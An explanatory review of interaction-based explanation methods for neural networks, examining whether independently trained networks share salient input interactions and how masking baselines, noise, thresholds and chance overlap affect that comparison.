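# Do independently trained neural networks share the same input interactions?

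## What an interaction is and what sharing one means

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps. Reading those steps one by one reveals very little about why the network produced a particular output. One family of explanation methods instead hides parts of the input, records how the output changes, and writes the output as a sum of contributions from groups of input variables. A group together with its numerical contribution is an *interaction*. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example sentence "he is a green hand". The words "green" and "hand" mean a beginner only when they appear together, so a network that has learned the idiom should show an effect for the pair that neither word has alone.

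Two networks with different starting values or designs have no neuron-to-neuron correspondence, but their interactions can be compared because both networks can process the same sentence. If both depend on the same groups of words, they may have learned the same thing from the task, or the method may return similar groups for almost any network. Most of the research comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which adapted its central formula from a 1963 paper on cooperative games by the economist John Harsanyi.

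### Masked inputs and baseline values

The method requires a single number for each input. The usual choice for a classifier that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label is the log-odds, $v(x) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 0 when $p$ is one half, about 2 when $p$ is 0.88, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. For a language model, $p$ is the probability of one chosen next token (a word or piece of a word).

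An input with $n$ variables has $2^n$ masked versions, one for each set $T$ of variables left visible. The version that shows only $T$ is written $x_T$, and the network's output on it is $v(x_T)$, or $v(T)$ for short. Ten words require 1,024 runs of the network, so *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten meaningful words from each prompt and leaves the rest in place as a fixed background. A background word cannot belong to a group, even where an effect depends on it.

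A pixel cannot be deleted from an image, and deleting a word changes the positions of the others, so the method replaces each hidden variable with a *baseline value* that stands for "absent". Li and Zhang use the variable's average over the dataset for tables and most images, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional point clouds. Lou and colleagues replace a word's internal vector with a fixed "no information" vector. *SPEX* (2025), a method from another group, replaces a word with an "unknown" token and blurs the hidden cells of an image. Hidden variables can also be filled with plausible values. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explains that values drawn without regard to the visible variables can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Values drawn to fit the visible variables avoid this problem but change the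 question that the explanation answers.

The choice of baseline values changes which interactions a function appears to have. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, work through the function $w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ at the input $x_p=3$, $x_q=4$. With baselines 2 and 3, hiding either variable sets the product to zero, so the whole output $w$ belongs to the pair. With both baselines at 1, the output splits into a constant of $2w$, single-variable effects of $-4w$ and $-3w$, and a pair effect of $6w$. The three extra terms all involve fewer variables than the real interaction. Ren and colleagues also measured, on 40 images, how much interaction strength survives masking or newly appears because of it, relative to the strength in the original image. Zero baselines scored 1.17 on handwritten digits and 0.66 on small colour photographs,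 while average-value baselines scored 0.30 and 0.80. Lower scores are better, so average values did better on the digits and zeros did better on the photographs. Baselines that the researchers fitted themselves did best, at 0.22 and 0.12, which is not very surprising because they had fitted them to keep spurious interactions small.

Masked inputs are also unlike the data most networks were trained on. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain-scan classifier that correctly reports a tumour but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. The errors lean consistently towards one class. Two classifiers that both drift towards "healthy" when patches are blacked out could therefore show matching interactions that reflect the black patches more than the tumours. How often this happens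 has to be measured. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compared three ways of masking words and found that its score for recognising interactions changed by at most 0.05.

### AND and OR interactions

An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every variable in the group is present. For a group $S$ its size is

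$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller groups inside $S$ already account for. Take two words with $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1\})=0.5$, $v(\{2\})=0.2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=2.0$. Separately the words contribute 0.5 and 0.2. Together they should then give 0.7, but the output is 2.0, and the difference belongs to the pair:

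$$I(\{1,2\})=2.0-0.5-0.2+0=1.3.$$

In game theory this quantity is called the Harsanyi dividend. The sum of the effects of all groups inside $T$, including the constant $v(\emptyset)$ for the empty group, equals $v(x_T)$ exactly for each of the $2^n$ masked inputs. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* proves that no other assignment of AND effects has this property. The output with everything hidden determines the effect of the empty group, the outputs with one visible variable then determine the single-variable effects, and so on for larger groups. Dividing each group's effect equally among its members gives the Shapley values, a well-known way of scoring single variables, which here are 1.15 for the first word and 0.85 for the second.

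Some evidence is redundant, and AND effects describe it clumsily. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the film review "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the score is 0 with both words hidden and −1 with one or both visible. AND effects then need three terms: −1 for each word and +1 for the pair, to cancel the double counting. An OR interaction, an effect that appears when at least one variable in the group is present, needs a single term of −1. Its formula runs the same alternating sum over hidden variables instead of visible ones, with $N$ the full set of variables:

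$$I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_{N\setminus T}).$$

Nothing stops anyone from applying the OR formula to the earlier two-word case as well:

| Group | Effect, AND terms only | Effect, OR terms only |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| {2} | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| {1, 2} | 1.3 | −1.3 |

Both columns reproduce all four outputs but give the pair opposite signs. In practice, the method divides each masked output into a part for AND terms and a part for OR terms, usually using the division with the smallest total of absolute effects. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) stress in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that this division is not unique.

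### Order, salience and sparsity

The *order* of an interaction is the number of variables in it. An interaction is *salient*, or an interaction primitive, if its absolute effect exceeds a threshold or ranks among the $k$ strongest. Li and Zhang set the threshold at 5 percent of the strongest effect on the same input and find roughly 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in their small networks. Chen and colleagues, in one experiment, keep the top 100. These cutoffs are conventions, and a looser one admits more weak interactions, which are the most exposed to noise.

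Why should there be so few strong effects among $2^n$ possible ones? Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that it follows from three conditions on the network's outputs:

1. There are no very high-order effects. Beyond some order $M$, smaller than $n$, every interaction is zero.
2. Confidence rises on average as more of the input is revealed. Individual words may still lower it.
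3. Confidence does not collapse under masking. If $\bar u(m)$ is the average gain over the fully masked input when $m$ variables are visible, then for any smaller number $m'$, $\bar u(m')\ge (m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ for some positive constant $p$. With $p=1.2$, showing half the variables must preserve at least about 44 percent of the gain.

Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of each order grows roughly as a power of $n$, while the number of possible groups grows exponentially. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) gives the number of salient interactions as on the order of $n^\kappa/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is between 0.9 and 1.2 in practice. The guarantee weakens when positive and negative effects of the same order nearly cancel, because the proof bounds their sum, which can be small even when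 many of the effects are large.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B), using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. Average confidence rose steadily with the number of visible words for 84 to 90 percent of sentences, and $p$ averaged between 1.1 and 1.2. The models had about 30 to 50 salient interactions per sentence out of 1,024 possible groups, well under the theoretical upper bounds of 184 to 293, though the counts varied widely between sentences. Sentences that broke the rising-confidence condition had somewhat more, 43 to 80 on average, so sparsity seems to hold even in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

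Sparsity is not inevitable, however. Suppose the output is +1 when an odd number of variables is visible and −1 when the number is even. Every group then has an effect, and the size of the effect doubles with each variable added to the group. Random noise in the outputs also spoils sparsity, because the formula for a group of ten adds up 1,024 noisy terms. Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task, specifically the need to work on partly hidden inputs, rather than from the network's architecture.

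All of this concerns one network at a time. The theorem limits how many salient groups a network has but doesn't determine which groups are salient, so two networks could each have 40 salient groups out of 1,024 and have none in common. Chen and colleagues note that sparse interactions that reproduce every masked output may still fail to transfer to another network.

Sparsity does change how much overlap to expect by chance. If each network drew its 40 groups at random from all 1,024, they would share between one and two on average, or about 4 percent. But the theorem's first condition rules out large groups. If both networks drew only from the 175 groups of one to three words, they would share about nine on average, or 23 percent, without either having learned anything about which words belong together. The expected overlap therefore depends on how the groups are drawn. Drawing uniformly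 from all 1,024 sets it too low and makes the networks' actual overlap look more significant than it is.

### Shared interactions

A *shared interaction* is a group that is salient in both networks on the same input. Li and Zhang define an overlap ratio as the number of groups salient in both networks divided by the number salient in the first, so the ratio depends on which network comes first. If network A has 40 salient groups, network B has 80, and 30 are common to both, the overlap is 75 percent from A's side and 37.5 percent from B's. Chen and colleagues extend the definition to any number of networks and count a group only if it is salient in all of them, so adding a network can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it. Lou and colleagues also require the group to push the output in the same direction in both networks. This is sensible because a pair of words that raises one model's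 score and lowers the other's is poor evidence that the two work alike.

Two different networks can hardly be expected to match more closely than one network matches itself after a trivial change to its input, so a network's agreement with itself helps in judging such numbers. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a multiple-choice question fixed and made trivial changes to the text around it, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". When the question was which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together went from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the language models they examined, most of the salient interactions changed sign or changed size by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

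### How independent the networks are

"Independently trained" covers several situations, and an overlap means something different in each.

The mildest form of independence is a change of random seed. The networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their starting values and perhaps in the order of the examples. Overlap between them shows that the shared interactions don't depend on particular starting values, but the architecture could still be responsible. Comparing different architectures on the same data, as Li and Zhang also do, addresses much of that concern, but the overlap could still come from the dataset. If photographs of birds happen to have blue backgrounds, every network trained on them can learn that accidental pattern, and only networks trained on separately collected data would show whether a shared interaction reflects the task or an accident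 of the dataset.

Independence is hardest to establish for large language models, because their training histories overlap. The models that Lou and colleagues compare include successive generations of the Qwen and LLaMA families. They also include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a LLaMA model trained further on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, which might resemble either model because it was derived from both. Lou and colleagues argue that lineage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since similarity is also high between families, and they leave the mechanism open. Their argument has some force, but different families still train on much of the same public text, some of it generated by earlier models, so comparing them is a weaker test of independence than their separate names suggest.

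### What an overlap could mean

The usual interpretation in this research is that shared interactions reflect structure the networks learned from the task. For example, "green hand" means a beginner regardless of a network's architecture, so a model that predicts text well has to capture that meaning somehow.

Alternatively, the extraction method itself may produce the agreement. Li and Zhang ask whether interactions might be just a "mathematical transformation" of the output. Two networks may react similarly to the same unnatural baseline. The search for the sparsest division into AND and OR terms may give similar-looking answers for different networks, and a procedure that extracts interactions from several networks at once, with a reward for common ones, will raise the overlap by design. Small groups of inputs may also dominate in every network, which would raise the overlap expected by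 chance.

A mixture seems more likely than either extreme, and the proportions may differ between small classifiers and language models. The formula itself does not create false agreement when the baseline is fixed and only AND terms are used. It then leaves no choices open, so two networks that give the same output on every masked input must have the same interactions.

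## What agreement on masked inputs implies about interactions

With a fixed baseline, two networks have equal AND interactions if and only if their masked outputs are equal. Comparing interactions is therefore another way of comparing how networks behave when parts of the input are missing. It provides much less evidence about how they behave on complete inputs, and even less about how they work internally.

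### Interactions and masked outputs determine each other

The definition computes the $2^n$ AND interactions from the $2^n$ masked outputs. To go back, add up the effects of all groups inside a visible set $T$, and collect the terms that belong to each masked output $v(x_L)$:

$$\sum_{S\subseteq T} I(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq T} v(x_L)\sum_{L\subseteq S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the right side reduces to $v(x_T)$. Suppose $L$ lacks $r$ of the variables in $T$. There are $\binom{r}{m}$ ways to add $m$ of them to $L$, so the inner sum is $\sum_{m=0}^{r}(-1)^m\binom{r}{m}=(1-1)^r$, which is 0 whenever $r$ is at least 1. Only the $L=T$ term remains, with a coefficient of 1.

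Now take two networks A and B, and write $d(T)=v_A(x_T)-v_B(x_T)$ for the gap between their outputs. Because the formula only adds and subtracts outputs,

$$I_A(S)-I_B(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,d(T).$$

All the interactions are equal if and only if the gap is zero on every masked input.

This partly answers Li and Zhang's worry that an interaction might be just a mathematical transformation of the output. An interaction is such a transformation, but the transformation is reversible, so it neither loses nor adds information. Li and Zhang propose checking whether different networks have similar salient groups, which in effect tests whether the networks respond alike to masking.

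These studies can count an interaction as shared even when its effects in the two networks differ in size. If network B's log-odds are twice network A's on every masked input, all of B's effects are also twice A's. With a threshold at 5 percent of each network's strongest effect, the overlap is then 100 percent, although the outputs are far apart. Conversely, effects of 0.11 and 0.09 count as a disagreement if the threshold is 0.10. Because an overlap ratio can hide large differences and exaggerate small ones, it helps to compare the effects themselves as well.

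### Why small groups match more easily

Real networks never agree exactly. The formula for a group of order $k$ contains $2^k$ masked outputs, each with a coefficient of $+1$ or $-1$. If the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on each masked input, their interactions differ by at most $2^k\varepsilon$. The difference reaches this limit when the gap between the outputs has size $\varepsilon$ on every masked input and changes sign each time one more variable becomes visible.

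Errors without such a pattern partly cancel. Chen and colleagues show that adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each masked output gives the interaction a noise variance of $2^k\sigma^2$. They derive the same result for OR interactions.

| Order $k$ | Largest possible difference | Noise variance | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2\varepsilon$ | $2\sigma^2$ | $1.4\sigma$ |
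| 3 | $8\varepsilon$ | $8\sigma^2$ | $2.8\sigma$ |
| 8 | $256\varepsilon$ | $256\sigma^2$ | $16\sigma$ |

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ in log-odds, a single word's effect can differ by at most 0.2 between the networks. For a group of eight words, the limit is 25.6, which guarantees nothing because it is larger than almost any real effect. If both networks have the same salience threshold, a group of $k$ words whose effect in A exceeds that threshold by more than $2^k\varepsilon$ must also be salient in B. Single words can easily meet this condition, but it is nearly impossible for large groups.

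Low-order interactions should match more often than high-order ones regardless of what the networks have learned. Several studies report this pattern, but part of it follows from how interactions are calculated, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that networks learn simple combinations in common and complicated ones separately. A fair control would add noise to one network's masked outputs, about as large as the gap between the two networks, and recompute its interactions. If their overlap with the original interactions falls with order as steeply as the overlap between the two networks does, noise alone would be enough to explain the decline.

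Both results can overstate the problem, because real gaps between networks are unlikely to look like independent noise. If B's log-odds are 0.3 higher than A's on every masked input, the gap cancels from every group except the empty one. If the gap is a sum of separate contributions from individual words, it cancels from every group of two or more. Large groups are affected only by the part of the gap that doesn't follow simple patterns like these, and the size of that part has to be measured.

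Noise can also create agreement. With normally distributed noise of $\sigma=0.02$ and a threshold of 0.1, a single word with no real effect would pass the threshold about 4 times in 10,000, a group of three about 8 percent of the time and a group of eight about 75 percent. Two networks with independent noise would then both mark the same group of eight as salient 57 percent of the time, and a study that ignored signs would count it as shared. Requiring the same sign would halve that rate. But noise this strong would make about 380 of the 1,024 groups in a ten-word input salient, and Ren and colleagues counted only 30 to 50 in their language models, so accidental agreement is probably uncommon.

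### Agreement on whole inputs is not enough

Researchers usually know that two networks give similar answers on complete inputs. That doesn't settle much about interactions. Take three variables, a baseline of 0 for each, and two functions:

$$v_1=2x_1x_2+x_3,\qquad v_2=x_1+x_2+x_3.$$

Both functions equal 3 at $x=(1,1,1)$. The first has an effect of 2 for the pair $\{1,2\}$ and 1 for $\{3\}$. The second has an effect of 1 for each variable alone. They share only $\{3\}$, so the overlap ratio is one half relative to the first function and one third relative to the second. The functions agree whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both visible or both hidden, and differ by 1 on the four masked inputs where exactly one of them is visible.

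A network's output on a complete input determines only the sum of all its interactions. With ten variables, that gives one equation for 1,024 unknowns. Equal accuracy determines even less, because two classifiers can both be right with very different log-odds.

The three conditions behind sparsity don't help either, although Chen and colleagues treat them as natural assumptions about trained networks. Both toy functions satisfy them. Neither has an interaction of order three. As one, two and then three variables become visible, the average output rises from 1/3 to 4/3 to 3 for $v_1$, and from 1 to 2 to 3 for $v_2$, which fits the third condition with $p=2$ and $p=1$ respectively. The conditions constrain averages within one network, so two networks can meet them and still have different interactions for most groups of variables.

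One reason networks trained on whole inputs might agree on masked ones, which they may never have seen, is that learning a rule also fixes the answers on unseen inputs. An example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that $8+6=2$ modulo 12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a lookup table with a learned rule for this task. Both fit the training sums perfectly, but only the rule gives the right answers for the rest. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and held out 40 percent of the pairs. Networks trained with two different learning algorithms reached 99.8 and 97.6 percent accuracy on the held-out pairs, so on average they must have given the same answer on at least 97 percent of them.

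Held-out sums are still proper sums, however, while a masked input may not be, depending on the baseline used to replace the masked number. Each number in these networks' input is a list of 31 entries containing a single 1. Setting the whole list to zero leaves a sum with a number missing, which has no correct answer, so two perfect adders could respond to it in completely different ways. Replacing the list with the encoding of the number 0 gives an ordinary sum, which does have a correct answer.

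Networks have some reason to agree on a half-hidden sentence, because "boring" by itself is evidence of a bad review and training data contain many short or fragmentary texts. Some models, including BERT, a language model that Chen and colleagues use, were also originally trained to predict hidden words. An image with half its patches blacked out less clearly has a correct label, so the task gives networks less reason to agree on it.

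### Similar interactions don't establish a shared mechanism

The formula uses only outputs, so it can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, a network with two linear layers has output $W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights. Replacing $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, can change the activity of the hidden layer but doesn't change any output, masked or unmasked, so every interaction stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse such networks and show that they can compute the same function with different internal representations, and different functions with similar ones. They also find that networks that tolerate random changes to their weights have to use representations specific to the task. Inferring similar representations from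 similar behaviour would be safer for networks known to tolerate such changes.

Networks that learned modular addition are a harder case, because researchers disagree about whether their mechanisms differ. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Their networks usually place the numbers around a circle. In the algorithm they call Clock, the network adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplication. In the one they call Pizza, it averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in, which requires only absolute values. For one circle, the score for a candidate answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ is

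$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w=2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. The extra factor makes the Pizza score weak when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, and networks compensate by combining several circles. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent.

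These formulas are simple enough to work out the interactions by hand. The table below uses a 12-hour clock, one circle, a baseline of 0 for each number, and the score of the correct answer as the output.

| Algorithm and frequency | Sum | Nothing visible | Each number alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, $k=1$ | 6 + 6 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Pizza, $k=1$ | 6 + 6 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Clock, $k=1$ | 1 + 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
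| Clock, $k=5$ | 1 + 1 | 0.5 | −1.37 | 3.23 |

Comparing two networks' interactions is not a reliable way to tell whether they use the same algorithm. For 6 + 6, Clock and Pizza have the same salient groups with the same signs, so a study would report complete overlap between two procedures that Zhong and colleagues consider qualitatively different. For 1 + 1, two networks running the same Clock procedure at different frequencies have effects of opposite sign. The two procedures in the first example and the two networks in the second all give the correct answer a score of 1.

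Trained networks do differ in frequency. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition and the composition of permutations. They found one general algorithm throughout, but the components each network used varied with the random seed. Even the number of components varied among 50 networks that were trained on permutations of five objects and differed only in seed. They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks' solutions come from a common family, but which ones each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

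In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together once the numbers are rearranged according to the neuron's frequency. The network combines sets from a handful of frequencies until only the correct answer fits them all. They compare the two versions to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their working lists differently.

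In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the first-layer neurons of hundreds of trained networks and found nearly the same geometry in the supposed Clock and Pizza designs. Both arrange the input pairs in a disc, the shape expected of Pizza. The disc even appeared in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The follow-up concludes that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

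This is good evidence against treating the two as unrelated, though it covers only modular addition. The networks can still differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, and their example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. Interactions can reflect this difference even if the internal geometry is the same.

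Networks can also differ in how many neurons they use for a computation. In Sager and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training spread the first layer's computation over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons. Equalising the strength of the learning signal that each neuron received raised this figure to 254. Both kinds of network passed the tests for the same wave-based algorithm, but the spread-out networks were more robust to deleted neurons, while the concentrated ones later learned subtraction about twice as fast. Predicting the effects of damage or retraining would therefore require knowing how widely the computation is spread. The interactions don't include this information because they are computed from the finished network's outputs.

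Explanations of a network's internal workings also have a uniqueness problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to list every possible subnetwork. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each one as a sequence of logic gates. None of the networks they trained had exactly one such interpretation, and the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

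XOR has only one set of AND interactions. When both inputs are 1 and their baselines are 0, each input has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −2. The set is unique because the method calculates it from the outputs on masked inputs, regardless of how the network computes those outputs. Adding OR terms removes some of this uniqueness, because the outputs can be split between AND and OR terms in different ways.

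*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the translation between the algorithm's steps and the network's activity can be arbitrarily complicated. The claim that two networks run the same algorithm therefore means little without a limit on how complicated the translation can be.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare networks without naming the algorithm they use. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether the network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. A score near 0 means it always does, and a score near 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks. They limit the translations between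 the two sets of activity to linear ones.

They tested the score on 600 transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates, and all were at least 96 percent accurate. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. But an exact sorter and an exact duplicate-finder would give the same answer for every list, including every masked list in which another number from 1 to 10 replaces the hidden one, so their interactions would be identical.

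Language models can differ in the same way. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them, even though any model that solves the task has to depend on the same names.

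## Overlap between small networks trained separately

Li and Zhang trained small networks on six classification tasks and counted how many of one network's salient groups were also salient in another. The overlap ranged from about 50 to 95 percent, depending on how strong a group's effect had to be in the first network to count. Random groups usually overlapped by less than 5 percent. A fairer random draw could close much of that gap, because this one made large and small groups equally likely, and trained networks probably favour small ones.

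### The tasks and the networks

Some pairs of networks had the same architecture and different starting values. Others had different architectures.

| Task | Input variables | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has X won this finished game of tic-tac-toe? | 9 squares | MLP-5, ResMLP-5 | 100% |
| Which indoor location produced these wifi readings? | Signal strengths | MLP-5, ResMLP-5 | 97.75% |
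| Is this handwritten digit a 3? | 8 parts of the digit | LeNet, ResNet-20, ResNet-32, ResNet-44, VGG-13, VGG-16 | 99.99–100% |
| Is this person wearing eyeglasses? | 9 parts of the face | AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-13 | 99.5–99.7% |
| Is this a bird or background? | 8 parts of the bird | AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 95.7–96.4% |
| What object do these 3D points form? | 9 parts of a motorbike | PointNet, PointNet++ | 97.4–98.6% |

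MLP-5 is a plain network with five layers. ResMLP-5 adds skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a comparison between them tests only a modest change in architecture. The image networks differ much more. LeNet is a small design from 1998, while ResNet-44 has 44 layers.

Every extra variable doubles the number of masked inputs, which rules out using single pixels. Li and Zhang instead marked parts by hand on 50 faces, 20 birds, 100 images of the digit 3 and 100 motorbikes. The parts of a face included the forehead, nose and left eye. Handwritten digits have no natural parts, so Li and Zhang chose eight keypoints on each digit and defined a part around each one. The background was not included in any part, and they averaged each effect over backgrounds that ranged from fully masked to fully visible.

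### How much the networks overlapped

For networks A and B on one input, with salient groups $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$, the overlap ratio is

$$\gamma(A\mid B)=\frac{|\Omega_A\cap\Omega_B|}{|\Omega_A|}.$$

Li and Zhang fixed B's threshold at 5 percent of B's strongest effect. They raised A's threshold in steps from 5 to 30 percent of A's strongest effect, which left fewer and stronger groups in $\Omega_A$. Across the tasks, the average overlap rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. Li and Zhang show most of these results only as curves, but they give exact values for pairs of VGG networks trained on the digit task. They also repeated the test with adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs deliberately changed by small amounts to make them harder to classify.

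| A's threshold | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Only the 5 percent column treats the two networks alike. With ordinary training, 39 percent of one VGG-13's salient groups were not salient in the other VGG-13, even though both had near-perfect accuracy. Some of this mismatch may come from the extraction method rather than the networks, because repeated extraction from a single network can also return different groups when the method includes OR terms.

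The higher figures depend on giving the two networks different thresholds. Suppose A has 10 groups above its 30 percent threshold, B has 40 above its 5 percent threshold, and 9 groups are in both sets. The overlap is then 90 percent of A's groups but 22.5 percent of B's. A group at 30 percent of A's strongest effect counts as shared even if it reaches only 5 percent of B's strongest effect, and even if its effect has the opposite sign in B.

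The threshold is lower for B so that trivial differences near a common cutoff don't count as disagreements. An overlap of 0.95 therefore means that nearly all of A's strongest groups have at least some effect in B, which is a weaker finding than 95 percent agreement between the networks.

Ren and colleagues, in the study that proved AND effects unique, did without a threshold. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their starting values on three tables of data, covering television news, census incomes and bicycle rentals. Their score adds up the effects of all groups, with $I_A(S)$ and $I_B(S)$ for the two networks:

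$$J=\frac{\sum_S \min\big(|I_A(S)|,|I_B(S)|\big)}{\sum_S \max\big(|I_A(S)|,|I_B(S)|\big)}.$$

Identical effects give a score of 1. With ordinary training, the five-layer networks scored between 0.25 and 0.40. This is consistent with the higher overlap ratios because $J$ also depends on the sizes of the effects. If all of B's effects were twice A's, the score would be 0.5, although the salient groups would be identical. The sums also include hundreds of very small effects, and there is little reason to expect those to match. Even so, scores this low mean that changing only the starting values can considerably alter the sizes of the effects.

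Adversarial training raised the scores of the five-layer networks to between 0.45 and 0.63. The extraction method was the same for both kinds of training, so the change in overlap is evidence that the method does not produce all of the agreement. However, the overlap could have risen because adversarial training makes networks depend less on large groups. More of their salient groups would then be small, and small groups coincide more often by chance. Li and Zhang found that adversarial changes to an image disturbed large groups far more than small ones. In a VGG-16 network, the disturbance was 0.81 times the original strength for single parts and 14.89 times for groups of six. Some increase with group size is expected, because the possible error in an interaction doubles with each added variable.

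### How much overlap chance would produce

For their random comparison, Li and Zhang drew two sets of groups, the same sizes as the real ones, from all $2^n$ possible groups. Each group in the first set has a probability of $|\Omega_B|/2^n$ of also being in the second, so this is the expected overlap, whatever the size of the first set. For 40 salient groups among 1,024, it is about 4 percent, the figure given earlier.

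Their own inputs had fewer variables. Nine variables give 512 groups and eight give 256, so with the 20 to 80 salient groups they report per input, the overlap expected by chance would be between 4 and 31 percent. The random overlaps were usually below 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that range because B would need fewer than 13 salient groups on an eight-variable input. Counting AND and OR groups separately would double the number of candidates, but the expected overlap could still be as high as 16 percent. The discrepancy doesn't overturn the result, because even 31 percent is well below the 56 and 61 percent that the VGG pairs reached at equal thresholds.

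More seriously, uniform drawing underestimates chance overlap when both networks respond mostly to small groups, as the earlier ten-word example showed. An eight-part input has only 8 single parts but 56 groups of five, so two networks that respond mostly to single parts have few ways to differ.

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose each network has 40 salient groups on a ten-variable input. Thirty of them are among the 55 groups of order 1 or 2, and the other ten are among the remaining 969 groups. If each network draws at random within these two pools, the expected number of shared groups is

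$$\frac{30\times30}{55}+\frac{10\times10}{969}\approx 16.4+0.1=16.5,$$

or about 41 percent of 40. Nothing about the task is needed to produce this agreement beyond a common preference for small groups. The same assumed split gives even higher figures on smaller inputs:

| Variables | Possible groups | Uniform chance overlap | Chance overlap with 30 of 40 groups of order 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
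| 10 | 1,024 | 3.9% | 41% |
| 9 | 512 | 7.8% | 51% |
| 8 | 256 | 16% | 64% |

The digit images had eight parts, and 64 percent is slightly more overlap than either VGG pair had with ordinary training at equal thresholds. The actual chance level for those networks could be much lower. It depends on how many of their salient groups have each order, which Li and Zhang don't report.

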